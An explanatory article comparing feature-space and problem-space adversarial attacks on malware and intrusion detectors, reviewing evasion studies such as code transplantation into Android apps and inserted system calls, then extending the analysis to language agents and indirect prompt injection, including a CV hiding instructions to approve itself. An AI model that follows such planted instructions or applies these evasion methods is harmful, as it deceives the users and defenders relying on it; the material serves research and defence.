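# Problem-space and feature-space attacks, and whether realizability constraints carry over to language agents

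## What is the difference between a problem-space and a feature-space attack?

A machine-learning model computes on numbers, so programs, network packets, photographs and documents must be converted into numbers before it can process them. To make the model err, a feature-space attack changes those numbers directly, whereas a problem-space attack changes the real object, which in turn changes the numbers. The distinction matters most in computer security, where an altered set of numbers may correspond to no program that anyone could write. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) report that more than 1,600 papers on attacking machine-learning systems had appeared in the preceding six years. Roughly 40 of them dealt with malware, and many of those covered only feature-space attacks.

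### An app as a list of yes-or-no properties

Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues presented in *Drebin* (2014), is a simple example of turning an object into numbers. It is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here malicious or benign. Without running the app, Drebin scans its disassembled code and its manifest, a file in which every Android app declares what it needs. It collects strings from both: permissions the app requests, hardware it uses, sensitive system functions it calls, and network addresses in the code. Arp and colleagues found roughly 545,000 different strings. Each string gets one position in a long list, and an app becomes a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the app contains the string. An app that sends messages to premium-rate numbers has a 1 at the position for permission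 to send SMS and a 0 at nearly all other positions.

Such a row is a feature vector. The feature space is the set of numerical representations that the model computes on, here all possible rows. The problem space is the set of real objects the system takes in, here apps. The feature mapping, usually written φ, is the function that turns a real object into its numerical representation, so an app z has the vector x = φ(z).

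Drebin's training gives every string s a weight w(s), and the detector adds up the weights of the strings that an app contains:

f(x) = Σ w(s), over all strings s in the app

Drebin labels the app malicious if the sum exceeds a threshold t. On 123,453 applications and 5,560 malware samples, it detected 94% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps.

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a trained model misjudges it. (Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning.) The arithmetic of evasion is easy when the model sums weights. Some strings have negative weights because they are common in harmless apps, and switching enough of their positions from 0 to 1 brings the total below t. This gives the attacker only a row of digits, and the attacker still needs an app that matches it.

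In their survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) write the two tasks as optimization problems. Here f is the classifier's decision and y is the correct label.

- Feature space: minimize distance(x′, x), subject to f(x′) ≠ y.
- Problem space: minimize cost(z′, z), subject to f(φ(z′)) ≠ y.

In a problem-space attack, the attacker searches over real objects, and φ maps each changed object to the features the classifier receives. An attack is realizable if the attacker could produce and deliver a real, working object that carries it out. Solving the feature-space problem does not guarantee that such an object exists.

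### Pictures, programs and traffic

φ causes little trouble with images because a digital picture is already an array of numbers, a set of colour values between 0 and 255 for each pixel, so changing a number changes the picture. The attacker can compute a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would move the model's output, and follow it step by step. In an example from Ling and colleagues, a classifier labels an altered photograph of a Persian cat a lionfish with 99.8% confidence. When the calculation ends, the attacker already has the altered image file. Attacks using physical objects are harder, since an attacker who prints a pattern on a pair of glasses has to account for angle, distance and lighting.

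Software is harder to alter subtly than an image, because a pixel can become slightly darker but an app either requests a permission or does not. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted an image attack to Android apps. Instead of requiring the altered input to look the same, they required the altered app to work the same. They therefore only added features, and only to the manifest. Even with those restrictions, they got their neural networks to misclassify up to 85% of malicious apps. Pierazzi and colleagues later objected that a simple check for permissions the code never uses would undo the additions. Such a check is a form of preprocessing, which is any step outside the model that alters or filters the input before it reaches the model.

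A deeper difficulty is that φ cannot be inverted. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors that track a program's calls to the operating system, notes that some points in feature space correspond to no executable program. Other points correspond to many, because feature extraction discards most of the program. φ also has no gradient to follow, since extracting strings from code is not a differentiable operation.

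Even a program close to the desired feature vector may not be close enough to evade detection. Suppose the desired vector includes one more system call. Working code needs valid parameters for the call and may have to import a library, and these additions can change other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unwanted changes, which come with making the modified object valid, side-effect features. The attacker aims for x + δ but gets x + δ + η, where δ is the intended change and η the side effects. Since η has no particular direction, it can raise or lower the classifier's score, and the finished program may be classified as malicious even if x + δ would not be.

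Attackers who work in the problem space start from the program instead. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of evading and hardening malware detectors, describes the established method for Android as transplanting self-contained pieces of code from harmless apps, each with a known effect on the features. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), an attacker can alter almost any feature that a scan of the file collects by adding useless material to the malware. But attackers can't change features freely or one at a time, and the resulting program must still satisfy the conditions Pierazzi and colleagues formalized: it must be reachable through the available changes, keep its original function, look plausible and survive preprocessing.

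Network intrusion detectors typically work on flow records, which summarize an exchange between two machines by its number of packets, number of bytes, duration and so on. Some of these numbers determine others. For example, ten packets carrying 5,000 bytes average 500 bytes each, so a vector that lists any other average cannot describe a real flow. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that its five attacks ignore such dependencies and can yield records that no real flow could generate. The paper considers changing features independently easier to justify for phishing pages, because the attacker builds the page and so decides most features of its address.

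Controllability describes which parts of the input an attacker can set directly, influence indirectly or not affect at all. For traffic, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) assumes that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers, which left 42 features open to change. A change to controllable features may still be unrealizable, because two features that the attacker can change may depend on each other. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), which studies detectors for industrial networks, concludes that feature-space success rates systematically overestimate realizable ones. The size of the gap depends on the detector and the attack.

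### What the attacker knows, and how studies count success

How much the attacker knows is separate from where the attack takes place. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but defends it as a test against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access only to the model's outputs, or to nothing at all. Studies use "grey-box" for everything in between. Definitions of black-box vary. Ling and colleagues report that there is no agreement on whether the term still applies when the attacker receives confidence scores along with labels, and Pierazzi and colleagues assume that even their "zero knowledge" attacker has a rough idea of what kind of features the detector extracts.

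An attacker without access to a model's internals can partly compensate by training a substitute. In the procedure Grosse and colleagues describe, the attacker queries the remote model, trains a substitute on the labels it returns, computes a white-box attack on the substitute, and tries that attack on the original. The attack often transfers, apparently because models trained for the same task have partly overlapping boundaries between classes.

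An attacker's knowledge of the model can affect which space they work in. A white-box attacker can follow the gradient to an ideal feature vector that no app produces. Someone who uploads files to an online scanner and looks at the verdicts has to work in the problem space, because the scanner accepts only files.

Studies usually measure attacks by their success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The rate depends heavily on how the study defines that goal. For a malware detector, a study may count a vector that crosses the threshold or a repackaged app that still runs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of tests of language models, where rates also depend on who or what judges success and on how many tries count as one attempt. If an attack works one time in ten, and a study allows ten independent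 tries and counts any success, the rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both 10% and 65% are correct, but comparing them doesn't show which system is safer.

Defenders also use attack calculations in adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. An inner step searches for the change that hurts the model most, and an outer step adjusts the model to handle that case correctly. NIST counts this among the most promising defences, though it somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Its value plausibly depends on which changes the inner step may make, so realizability matters here too, because it affects which attacks the model learns to withstand.

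### Language agents

A language model also maps its input text to vectors. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are units from the model's vocabulary, usually words or parts of words. The model's first layer then replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) studies attacks that add a perturbation directly to these vectors, which makes them clear examples of feature-space attacks.

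*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) observes that embeddings altered in this way do not correspond to words, and that most threat models exclude them because hosted services take text. It adds that people with full access to an open model can feed it any vectors they like, so the attack is realizable for them. Whether an attack is realizable can therefore depend as much on the attacker's access as on the kind of data. Altering tokens instead of embeddings does not fully remove the problem, because some token sequences are unreachable, meaning that the model's tokenizer does not produce them from any text.

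A language agent is a language model that works through steps, calls tools and acts on what they return. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) emphasizes that the model itself produces only text. When that text contains a tool call, such as a request to read a file or search the web, the surrounding software runs the call and holds any credentials the call needs.

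Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, reconstructed the agent loop from Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, and report that the vast majority of popular agents share the design. The software starts with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of each tool. It adds the user's request and sends everything to the model as a single sequence of tokens, called the context. If the reply contains tool calls, the software executes them, appends the results and sends the longer sequence back. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, sometimes after dozens of rounds. If the sequence exceeds the model's maximum input, the software replaces it with a selection or summary of its contents, and the model no longer receives whatever was left out.

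Many agents also have a memory, which Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes as the ability to persist, organize and selectively recall information across interactions. *PersistBench* (2026) formalizes the simplest design, in which the memory is a set of written statements about the user, M = {m₁, …, mₙ}, and each new session begins with a prompt that combines all of them with the new query q. Other designs retrieve only the entries that seem relevant.

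*LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, represents the assembly step as a prompt-construction map Γ, which turns the context material at step t into the model's input, xₜ = Γ(Cₜ). Γ does roughly for an agent what φ does for a detector, except that the attacker supplies the whole app, while an agent's input mixes text from the developer, the user and the author of the web page the agent has just opened. In that respect, an agent's context is more like a network flow, where the victim writes one side of the traffic.

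In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that an agent reads while doing a user's task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. This can work because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Agents do put separators between trusted and untrusted parts, but Wang, Li and colleagues explain in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) that the model still processes the whole prompt as one sequence. Of the 37 attack papers they reviewed, 28 assumed a black-box attacker. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) adopts a typical threat model for indirect injection: the attacker can edit outside content, but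 cannot directly edit the user's instruction, the system prompt or the model's parameters. A channel is a route by which outside content reaches an agent, and the three that matter here are text, tools and memory.

Some of the limits that stop attackers of malware and traffic detectors from producing every attack they can compute may also apply to attackers of language agents, though in a different form. One argument against this is that the attacker writes text and the agent reads text, so a doctored web page is already a real object and nothing has to be converted back from numbers. But the attacker writes only part of the sequence the agent reads, while other people control the rest, and the planted text may have to get past a filter, a summary or a retrieval step before it can affect what the agent does. The limits may also differ between a web page, a tool result and a stored memory.

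## What conditions must an attack meet to be realizable?

Pierazzi and colleagues described the limits on attackers in general mathematical terms, and studies of malware detectors, such as *REPLICANT*, still build on their work. They start with a feature-space attack, replace changes to the numbers that represent an object with changes to the object itself, and require the changed object to meet four conditions. The scheme is not specific to malware, so they could also use it to compare attacks on images, audio, documents and programs.

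Two earlier papers provided a basis for these conditions. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, used gradients to evade detectors of malicious PDF files. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, attacked systems that identify programmers by their coding style. Moving a single declaration in the code shifts several features at once, by amounts the attacker generally can't control. A chosen feature vector may also require a combination that the programming language forbids, so that no code matches it. The researchers therefore transformed the code itself, using the system's scores as a guide, and reduced the accuracy of two attribution methods from over 88% to 1%.

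### The attack as an optimization problem

As before, z is a real object and x = φ(z) is its feature vector. The attacker wants the classifier to put the object in a target class t, such as "benign". An objective function f_t measures how far the attacker is from that goal, and it is negative when the classifier chooses t. In feature space, the attacker looks for a change δ:

minimize f_t(x + δ), subject to δ ⊨ Ω

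The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and Ω stands for the feature-space constraints, which limit how the feature values can change. In a Drebin vector, every entry must stay 0 or 1, and an attacker who only adds material can turn zeros into ones but not the reverse. For a flow record, Ω would include the dependencies between packet counts, byte counts and averages. The attack is low-confidence if the attacker stops as soon as f_t drops below zero, and high-confidence if the attacker pushes further past the boundary.

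*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of attack: feature-space attacks that ignore such rules, attacks that obey them, and problem-space attacks. Attacks that obey the rules are more realistic than those that ignore them, but they still produce only a feature vector.

To get an object, the attacker needs operations on objects. A transformation turns one object into another, for example by adding a piece of code to an app. The attacker applies a sequence of them, T = Tₙ ∘ … ∘ T₁, starting with T₁, and the problem becomes:

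minimize f_t(φ(T(z))), subject to T(z) ⊨ Γ

Γ stands for the problem-space constraints.

### Four conditions on the changed object

Γ has four parts, each with its own symbol:

- Available transformations (𝒯): every step in T is a change that the attacker can make.
- Preserved semantics (Υ): ⟦z⟧^τ = ⟦T(z)⟧^τ for every automated test τ in Υ. In words, the original and the changed object give the same result on each test.
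- Plausibility (Π): π(T(z)) = 1 for every manual test π in Π, where 1 means that the object passes.
- Robustness to preprocessing (Λ): A(T(z)) = T(z) for every operation A in Λ. In words, the preprocessing that the attacker expects leaves the object as it was.

The changes an attacker can make depend on the attacker as well as the object. Pixel values must stay within their range no matter who changes them. But some changes to a program require its source code, and *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* points out that criminals who buy finished malware may not have it.

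"Semantics" means what the object must keep doing or meaning. Altered malware must still steal the data or encrypt the disk, and an altered photograph of a cat must still show a cat. Plausibility concerns how the object looks to a person who inspects it. An app could work and still be implausible because it contains code that no programmer would write.

The preprocessing condition covers operations such as filtering noise from a recording or deleting code that can never run. Taken literally, its formula requires more than an attacker needs, which is only for the misclassification to survive. Pierazzi and colleagues themselves credit an attack on speech recognition with robustness to random noise and MP3 compression, even though both alter the recording. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*,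 later renamed this condition "absent artifacts", meaning that the attack should leave no giveaway traces.

The problem-space constraints Γ determine the feature-space constraints Ω, because what an attacker can do to an object limits how its features can change. Γ is usually stricter. For instance, an attacker may want an altered app to be about as large as harmless apps, but if the detector doesn't record size, no constraint on feature vectors can express that requirement.

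Pierazzi and colleagues used the four conditions to describe eleven published attacks, including their own. The table below condenses six of their entries.

| Target | Available changes | Preserved semantics | Robustness to preprocessing | Plausibility | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Pixel values from 0 to 255 | Limit on the size of the change | Not considered | Change too small to notice | None |
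| Audio | Added noise, within the permitted range | Limit on the loudness of the change | Survives random noise and MP3 compression, but not playback through the air | Resembles faint background noise | None |
| Source code (authorship) | Fixed set of code transformations | Follows from the design of the transformations | Avoids layout, which is trivial to normalize | Survey of developers | Close to none |
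| PDF malware | Adding or removing parts of the document | Sandbox test of its network activity | Fails if the defender removes spurious features | File still opens in a reader | Close to none |
| Windows malware | Extra bytes at the end of the file | Extra bytes don't affect the code | Fails if the defender strips the extra bytes | Not considered | None |
| Android malware (their own attack) | Code from harmless apps | Added code never runs | Survives removal of redundant code and unlinked resources | Added code comes from real apps | Present |

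For images, a single limit on the size of the change is enough to preserve both semantics and plausibility. That doesn't work for programs, where changing one byte can break the file and adding a megabyte may leave it working. The table also makes gaps easy to spot, such as the Windows attack that a defender could undo by trimming the file. However, the authors assigned the ratings themselves and rated their own attack well, and later tests of it gave less favorable results.

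### Side-effect features

For all seven attacks on software and documents in the full comparison, φ is neither invertible nor differentiable, but for images, faces, audio and text it is at least differentiable.

The changed object has the features φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η, where η represents the side effects. Code whose own features are exactly δ can still cause side effects, because merging it into the malware may require resolving name clashes and declaring classes. The same addition can produce a different η in different programs. In a binary feature vector, for example, an unwanted string changes nothing if the program already contained it.

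Pierazzi and colleagues compare this to projection, the step in numerical optimization that moves a solution from outside the permitted region back into it. In the feature space, a boundary separates "malicious" from "benign". Ω encloses a region of that space, and Γ encloses a smaller part of that region, possibly in disconnected pieces. The gradient leads the attacker to the best point in the larger region. If that point is outside the smaller one, the attacker has to move to a point inside it, and η is the displacement between the two. An attacker who aimed for the highest possible confidence can't gain from the move, because the smaller region contains nothing better than the best point of the larger one, but an attacker who stopped just past the boundary may end up on either side of it. In ordinary optimization the projection can often be calculated, but no formula describes Γ, so the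 attacker has to search for a permitted point.

Suppose a linear detector, like Drebin, adds up the weights of a program's properties and flags any program that scores above 0. The attacker's program scores 4, and the attacker can add properties but not remove them. Two properties that are common in harmless programs have weights of −3 and −2. In feature space, adding both gives 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, and the program passes. But the attacker can't add the second property without also adding another, which has a weight of +1.5. The real program therefore scores 4 − 3 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the detector still flags it. If the attacker can also add a third property with a weight of −1 and no side effects, the feature-space score falls to −2 and the real score to −0.5, so the real program passes.

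With w for the vector of weights, the general rule for a linear detector is:

f(x + δ + η) = f(x) + w·δ + w·η

The intended changes must outweigh both the original score and the side effects. This gives attackers one reason to aim well past the boundary, although each addition may bring more side effects.

An attack can have many side effects and still succeed. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) repaired and reran Pierazzi and colleagues' Android attack. Against Drebin, the attack planned to change an average of 5.0 features per app but actually changed 20.7, because the plan left out features that came in with imported dependencies. Every altered app still evaded the detector. In preliminary experiments, *PAD* (2023), a study of defences for malware detectors, found that side effects did not noticeably weaken attacks on a refined version of Drebin's features. Both results concern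 Drebin-style features, and side effects could weaken attacks more against a detector that gives the unwanted features large positive weights.

### What a feature-space attack proves

Searching for a real object can take a lot of work, so it helps to know when the search can't succeed. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under Ω. They suppose that some valid sequence T fools the classifier. Each step in T shifts the features, and the shifts add up to a total change δ†. Since Γ is at least as strict as Ω, δ† satisfies Ω, so it is itself a successful feature-space attack.

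This lets defenders rule out real attacks by studying vectors alone, provided that Ω follows from what attackers can do. The argument fails if Ω includes an arbitrary limit. For example, Grosse and colleagues allowed their attack to change at most 20 features. If it had failed, an attacker willing to change 50 might still have succeeded.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* describes a case where the argument does rule attacks out. The attacker can apply transformations from a set M any number of times. If these transformations can only raise feature values, and the classifier is monotonic, meaning that higher feature values never lower the score, then no sequence of them can change a "malicious" verdict to "benign". In the worked example, the detector would need to have no negative weights, and an attacker who can only add features could then not lower its score.

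The guarantee holds for a count of readable strings, which can only go up when the attacker adds strings, but not for the proportion of a particular character, which can go down. The paper also proves a converse, that any detector robust against M can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitably processed features. However, this robustness can reduce accuracy. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a monotonic detector for Windows malware that had many false positives and detected 13% less malware on average.

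The existence of a feature-space attack does not guarantee a realizable one. In the worked example, suppose only the first two properties are available. Adding both succeeds in feature space. But the real sample scores 1 with the first property, 3.5 with the second and its side effect, and 0.5 with both. The detector flags it in all three cases, so no realizable attack exists even though the necessary condition holds. *Phantomware* (2026), which proposes a way to generate extra training data for malware detectors, raises this as a practical problem for defenders, who can't rely on attacks to supply the examples they need because a given malware sample may yield no evasive variants.

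For a guarantee, Pierazzi and colleagues add a second requirement to the first:

for every δ ⊨ Ω, there is a T such that T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ

The requirement is that the attacker can produce every permissible feature change exactly, without side effects, and knows how to do so. It covers all permissible changes, not just the best one, because a transformation that leads to the ideal vector is useless to an attacker who can't find it. Images come close to meeting this requirement because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

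Together, the two requirements are sufficient, but they are much stricter than necessary, because an attacker needs only one working object on the desired side of the decision boundary. The Android attack that Pierazzi and colleagues built evades Drebin even though it has side effects and so doesn't meet the second requirement. In such cases, which probably include most attacks on software, neither theorem settles whether a real attack exists. An attacker who can control some features exactly can partly get around this by searching only within those features.

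### How attackers search

In a gradient-driven search, the attacker works out which feature changes would help most, then chooses transformations that should produce them. This requires an approximate inverse of φ, such as a list of known code fragments and the features each one adds. In a problem-driven search, the attacker makes random changes to the object, observes the classifier's response, and builds on the changes that help. One attack on PDF detectors used genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates candidates and keeps the best. Quiring and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sequences of moves and spends more effort on the promising ones. Hybrid searches rely heavily on both approaches.

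A problem-driven search needs only the classifier's output, but it may take many queries. If the attacker has the model or a good substitute, a gradient-driven search can calculate more of its steps instead of querying the classifier, though the side-effect features η can make those calculations inaccurate.

Pierazzi and colleagues considered it generally infeasible to compute the exact impact of side effects in advance. Scano and colleagues dispute this. They build a matrix E with one row per feature and one column per transformation, where each entry is +1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the transformation adds the feature, leaves it alone or removes it. If t is a list of zeros and ones recording which transformations the attacker uses, then:

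x′ = x + Π(Et)

Here Π corrects the feature values so that they remain possible, which means a feature that two transformations both add counts only once. (This Π is unrelated to the plausibility tests, which use the same symbol.) Since E includes the side effects, the attacker can calculate a gradient over transformations instead of features. In a three-feature example, this gradient correctly identifies the best change, which lowers the score by 0.5. Hiding the most incriminating feature would look better if side effects were ignored, but it introduces another feature whose weight cancels the benefit.

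Scano and colleagues could fill in the matrix for Drebin by simple string matching, but they make small, separate changes, whereas Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted whole sections of code. Both groups agree that the dependencies of such transplants are infeasible to predict, so they disagree less than it first appears. Whether an attacker can foresee side effects seems to depend on how large the changes are and how simple the features are.

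### How firm the conditions are

No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave identically. Quiring and colleagues therefore designed each transformation to preserve behaviour as far as possible. The formal definition uses tests instead of requiring equivalence, so the condition is only as strict as the tests.

Scano and colleagues found that this matters a great deal. Pierazzi and colleagues had designed the code they added to apps never to run, and had checked that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator. When Scano and colleagues ran the original attack code against Drebin, it produced only 4 apps from 100 attempts. After one repair, all 100 apps installed, but none of the 50 they tested ran properly. After a second repair, all 50 ran without crashing, and 32 made the same monitored system calls as the originals (32 is the figure in the paper's table;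 its text gives 38). Scano and colleagues were presenting a rival attack, and they acknowledge that the older one is sensitive to the versions of the software tools it uses. But they saw the same pattern in apps released by the developers of another attack. All 100 installed, but only 8 of 50 passed the full comparison.

Stricter tests can also reject apps that work. In one study, 4 of the 50 apps produced by the study's own attack failed the tests, 2 of them because of a limitation of the monitoring tool. The success rate of a problem-space attack is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the tests used.

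Plausibility is even harder to define because it depends on human judgement. The 15 participants who examined Quiring and colleagues' transformed code had difficulty telling it from unmodified code. Pierazzi and colleagues based their claim of plausibility on taking their additions from real apps and checking that statistics of the altered apps stayed roughly similar to those of harmless ones. Scano and colleagues object that nobody tested this claim on people, and they would drop plausibility as a strict requirement because fooling a detector and fooling an analyst are different goals.

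Each position makes sense for a different kind of attacker. A programmer who wants to frame a colleague needs code that convinces a reader. Someone who sends malware to thousands of phones may do the damage before a human analyst sees the code, if one ever does. Pierazzi and colleagues also had mass production in mind, but they worried about a different kind of suspicion, since antivirus companies often classify a program as malicious simply for using obfuscation (making code deliberately hard to read).

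Scano and colleagues would also relax the preprocessing condition. They argue that removing unreachable code is difficult and prone to error, and that no machine-learning malware detector to date does it. Pierazzi and colleagues are concerned instead with how long an attack will keep working. Features that preprocessing can easily remove are usually the first to change when developers improve a model, so an attack that relies on them may soon fail. The formal definition can accommodate both views, because Λ can be left empty for current detectors and extended for future ones. As a result, two studies can both report realizable attacks while holding them to different standards.

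Pierazzi and colleagues invite others to add constraints, and cost is an obvious candidate. Under Γ, a transformation is either available or unavailable, whereas the problem-space formula in the survey by Ling and colleagues minimizes cost. A limit on queries would be another candidate, since a real detector may not answer an unlimited number. The four conditions also leave out delivery, meaning whether the altered object reaches the model.

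## How far do feature-space tests misjudge the danger to malware detectors?

Feature-space tests can overstate the danger to a malware detector when the vectors that fool it match no working program. They can also understate the danger when a defence makes attackers change more features and the tester assumes that this means more work. The Android experiment that Pierazzi and colleagues ran alongside their theory shows how a defence can look stronger than it is. Later studies, most from 2025 and 2026, ran malware again after modifying it and found that many attacks are weaker than feature-space tests suggest.

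### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack, which transplants code from harmless apps into malicious ones, on Drebin and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin that other researchers had proposed in 2017. Both detectors score an app by adding up the weights of its features. In Drebin a few features carry large weights, so changing a few of them may be enough to make a malicious app pass as harmless. Sec-SVM caps the size of every weight during training, which spreads the evidence over many features. If no weight can exceed k and the detector flags every app that scores above 0, an attacker whose app scores f(x) has to change at least f(x)/k features. For example, an app with a score of 2 needs at least ten changes if the cap is 0.2.

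The dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. The researchers labeled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through dozens of antivirus engines. They counted an app as harmless if no engine flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and they dropped apps flagged by one to three. They trained the detectors on a random two thirds of the apps and tested on the rest. Splitting the apps by date would have been closer to real use, but malware changes over time, and they wanted to be sure that any evasion was due to their attack and not to outdated training data.

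The attacker in this experiment knew everything about the detector. The researchers attacked only malware that the detector caught before they modified it, which left 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps for Drebin and 4,108 for Sec-SVM. They ran a low-confidence attack and a high-confidence attack. The high-confidence attack kept modifying each app until it scored like a typical harmless one.

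Every app that Pierazzi and colleagues managed to build evaded both detectors at both confidence levels. Modifying an app took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than about 33 minutes. They concluded that someone could offer such modifications as a commercial service.

The 100% success rate excludes apps on which FlowDroid, the program-analysis tool behind the transplants, failed. According to the paper's appendix, it failed on 10.5% of the apps in the low-confidence attack on Drebin and 15% in the high-confidence attack. Against Sec-SVM, it failed on 19.6% and 26.7%, respectively. The researchers attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype, not to a theoretical limit. They may be right, but an attacker using the same tool would have had the same failures. If these count against the attack, its success rate falls to between 73.3% and 89.5%.

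### Why counting features overrates Sec-SVM

The original evaluation of Sec-SVM measured an attacker's effort by distance in feature space, which for yes-or-no features is the number of features changed. Sec-SVM does well by that measure because evading it takes more changes than evading Drebin. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that the measure overestimates its robustness, because their attacker transplants pieces of code, and a single piece adds many features at once. When they compared the altered apps on general properties such as size, the apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little from those that evaded Drebin, and most stayed within the range of harmless apps.

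In the rerun by Scano and colleagues, the repaired attack's planned changes came to 13.3 features per app against Sec-SVM, 2.7 times as many as against Drebin. With side effects included, the total against Sec-SVM was 26.6, less than a third more than the 20.7 against Drebin.

Scano and colleagues' own attack makes small, separate changes instead, and there the feature count was accurate. It evaded Drebin with an average of 1.0 changed features and Sec-SVM with 6.2, the same as an idealized feature-space attack without side effects. The attack succeeded every time, and the files grew by an average of 0.17%. The sixfold increase didn't stop it because multiplying an attacker's work helps only if that work was substantial to begin with.

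Hardening had some effect in the original experiment because the tool failed more often when it had to transplant more code. If every failed build counts as a detection, Drebin would catch roughly 560 of the 5,952 malicious test apps under the low-confidence attack, and Sec-SVM roughly 800. But Sec-SVM missed about 1,200 more unmodified malicious apps than Drebin did. Part of that gap arose because the researchers used their own version of Sec-SVM, which didn't train quite as well as the standard software they used for Drebin.

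### Weak points in earlier attacks

Pierazzi and colleagues also argued that three earlier attacks had proved less than they seemed to. One was the attack by Grosse and colleagues, with its removable manifest entries and arbitrary limit of 20 changed features.

Rosenberg and colleagues (2018) attacked Windows detectors that monitor running programs by making malware issue extra system calls that accomplish nothing. Pierazzi and colleagues pointed out that a defender could filter these calls from the record, and that the attack's way of redirecting calls is a known sign of malware. *Tarallo* also points out that Rosenberg and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the detector misjudged an edited record of calls, without checking the record that the modified program produced when it ran. But *Tarallo*'s own attack also inserts calls that do no useful work, and the paper leaves ways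 of removing them to future research.

The third target was an attack by Yang and colleagues (2017), which also transplanted code between Android apps. It broke most of the apps it changed. Apps began to fail after ten or more modifications on average, whereas evading Sec-SVM took more than 50 in Pierazzi and colleagues' experiments. Pierazzi and colleagues' own attack later faced the same criticism. As the previous section described, none of their apps ran properly in Scano and colleagues' tests until the second repair. The original code could not build any apps against Sec-SVM.

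Whether removable traces matter depends on what the defender checks and whether the attacker knows about it. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack on Windows malware detectors that adds functions which run but have no effect. A simple rule that flags executable code outside its usual place in the file caught every modified program, but it also flagged 9.5% of harmless ones. A narrower rule, based on the structure of the added code, caught 99.9% with 0.1% false alarms. Rearranging the added code reduced that rule's detection rate to 10.5%, but it also made the attack less effective against one of the three detectors, where the success rate fell from 85.0% to 50.7% at the more permissive of two settings. A check outside the model can therefore weaken an attack even when the attacker knows how to evade it.

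### Malware that behaves differently each time

*Tarallo* compares the two spaces most directly, because it tests attacks on the same detector in both. The detector is a neural network that classifies the sequence of system calls a program makes while it runs. In the feature-space test, the researchers inserted calls into sequences recorded from real malware. Between 97% and 99% of the edited sequences evaded detection, depending on the dataset and on how many calls the researchers could insert.

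They then modified the malware itself, ran it again and classified the new recordings. This time the success rate ranged from 57% to 99%. The 99% comes from only 73 runs, in which the programs offered very few kinds of call to insert and the attack could add at most 5% extra calls. With the widest choice of calls and the highest limit on extra calls, one version of the attack succeeded in 57% of 1,414 runs and another in 65% of 1,571.

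The main reason is that malware often behaves differently from one run to the next. Its calls depend on the state of the machine and the network, on how the operating system schedules its work, and sometimes on deliberate randomness. An inserted call that would disguise one sequence may be in the wrong place in another. The version that did better on the largest set of runs was designed to handle this by looking for insertions that worked on several recordings of the same program.

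Allowing more extra calls helped the attacks in feature space but was associated with lower success in the real runs. The researchers attribute the lower success to the fragility of attacks with many insertions. But the looser limits also admitted programs that the stricter ones had excluded, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra calls.

Between 47% and 63% of runs evaded a second detector that the attacker did not know. This result is harder to interpret because the second detector did not reliably recognize the original malware at its recommended setting. The researchers therefore made it more sensitive, but it then wrongly flagged between 10% and 33% of harmless programs, a rate that few organizations could tolerate.

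### How many evasive files still work

Changing a real file doesn't guarantee a working attack either. According to Ling and colleagues, a modified Windows program must preserve its file format, its ability to run and its malicious behaviour. Each is harder to check than the one before, and a study that skips the later checks may count broken files as successful attacks.

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) checks only the file format when judging whether an attack is realizable. In its evaluation, 29.3% of attacks succeeded and 92.4% of the files passed the structural checks, which together give a success rate of about 27%. The paper's overall figure of 24.9% appears to apply the 92.4% factor twice. Either way the reduction is small, but a file with a valid structure may still crash.

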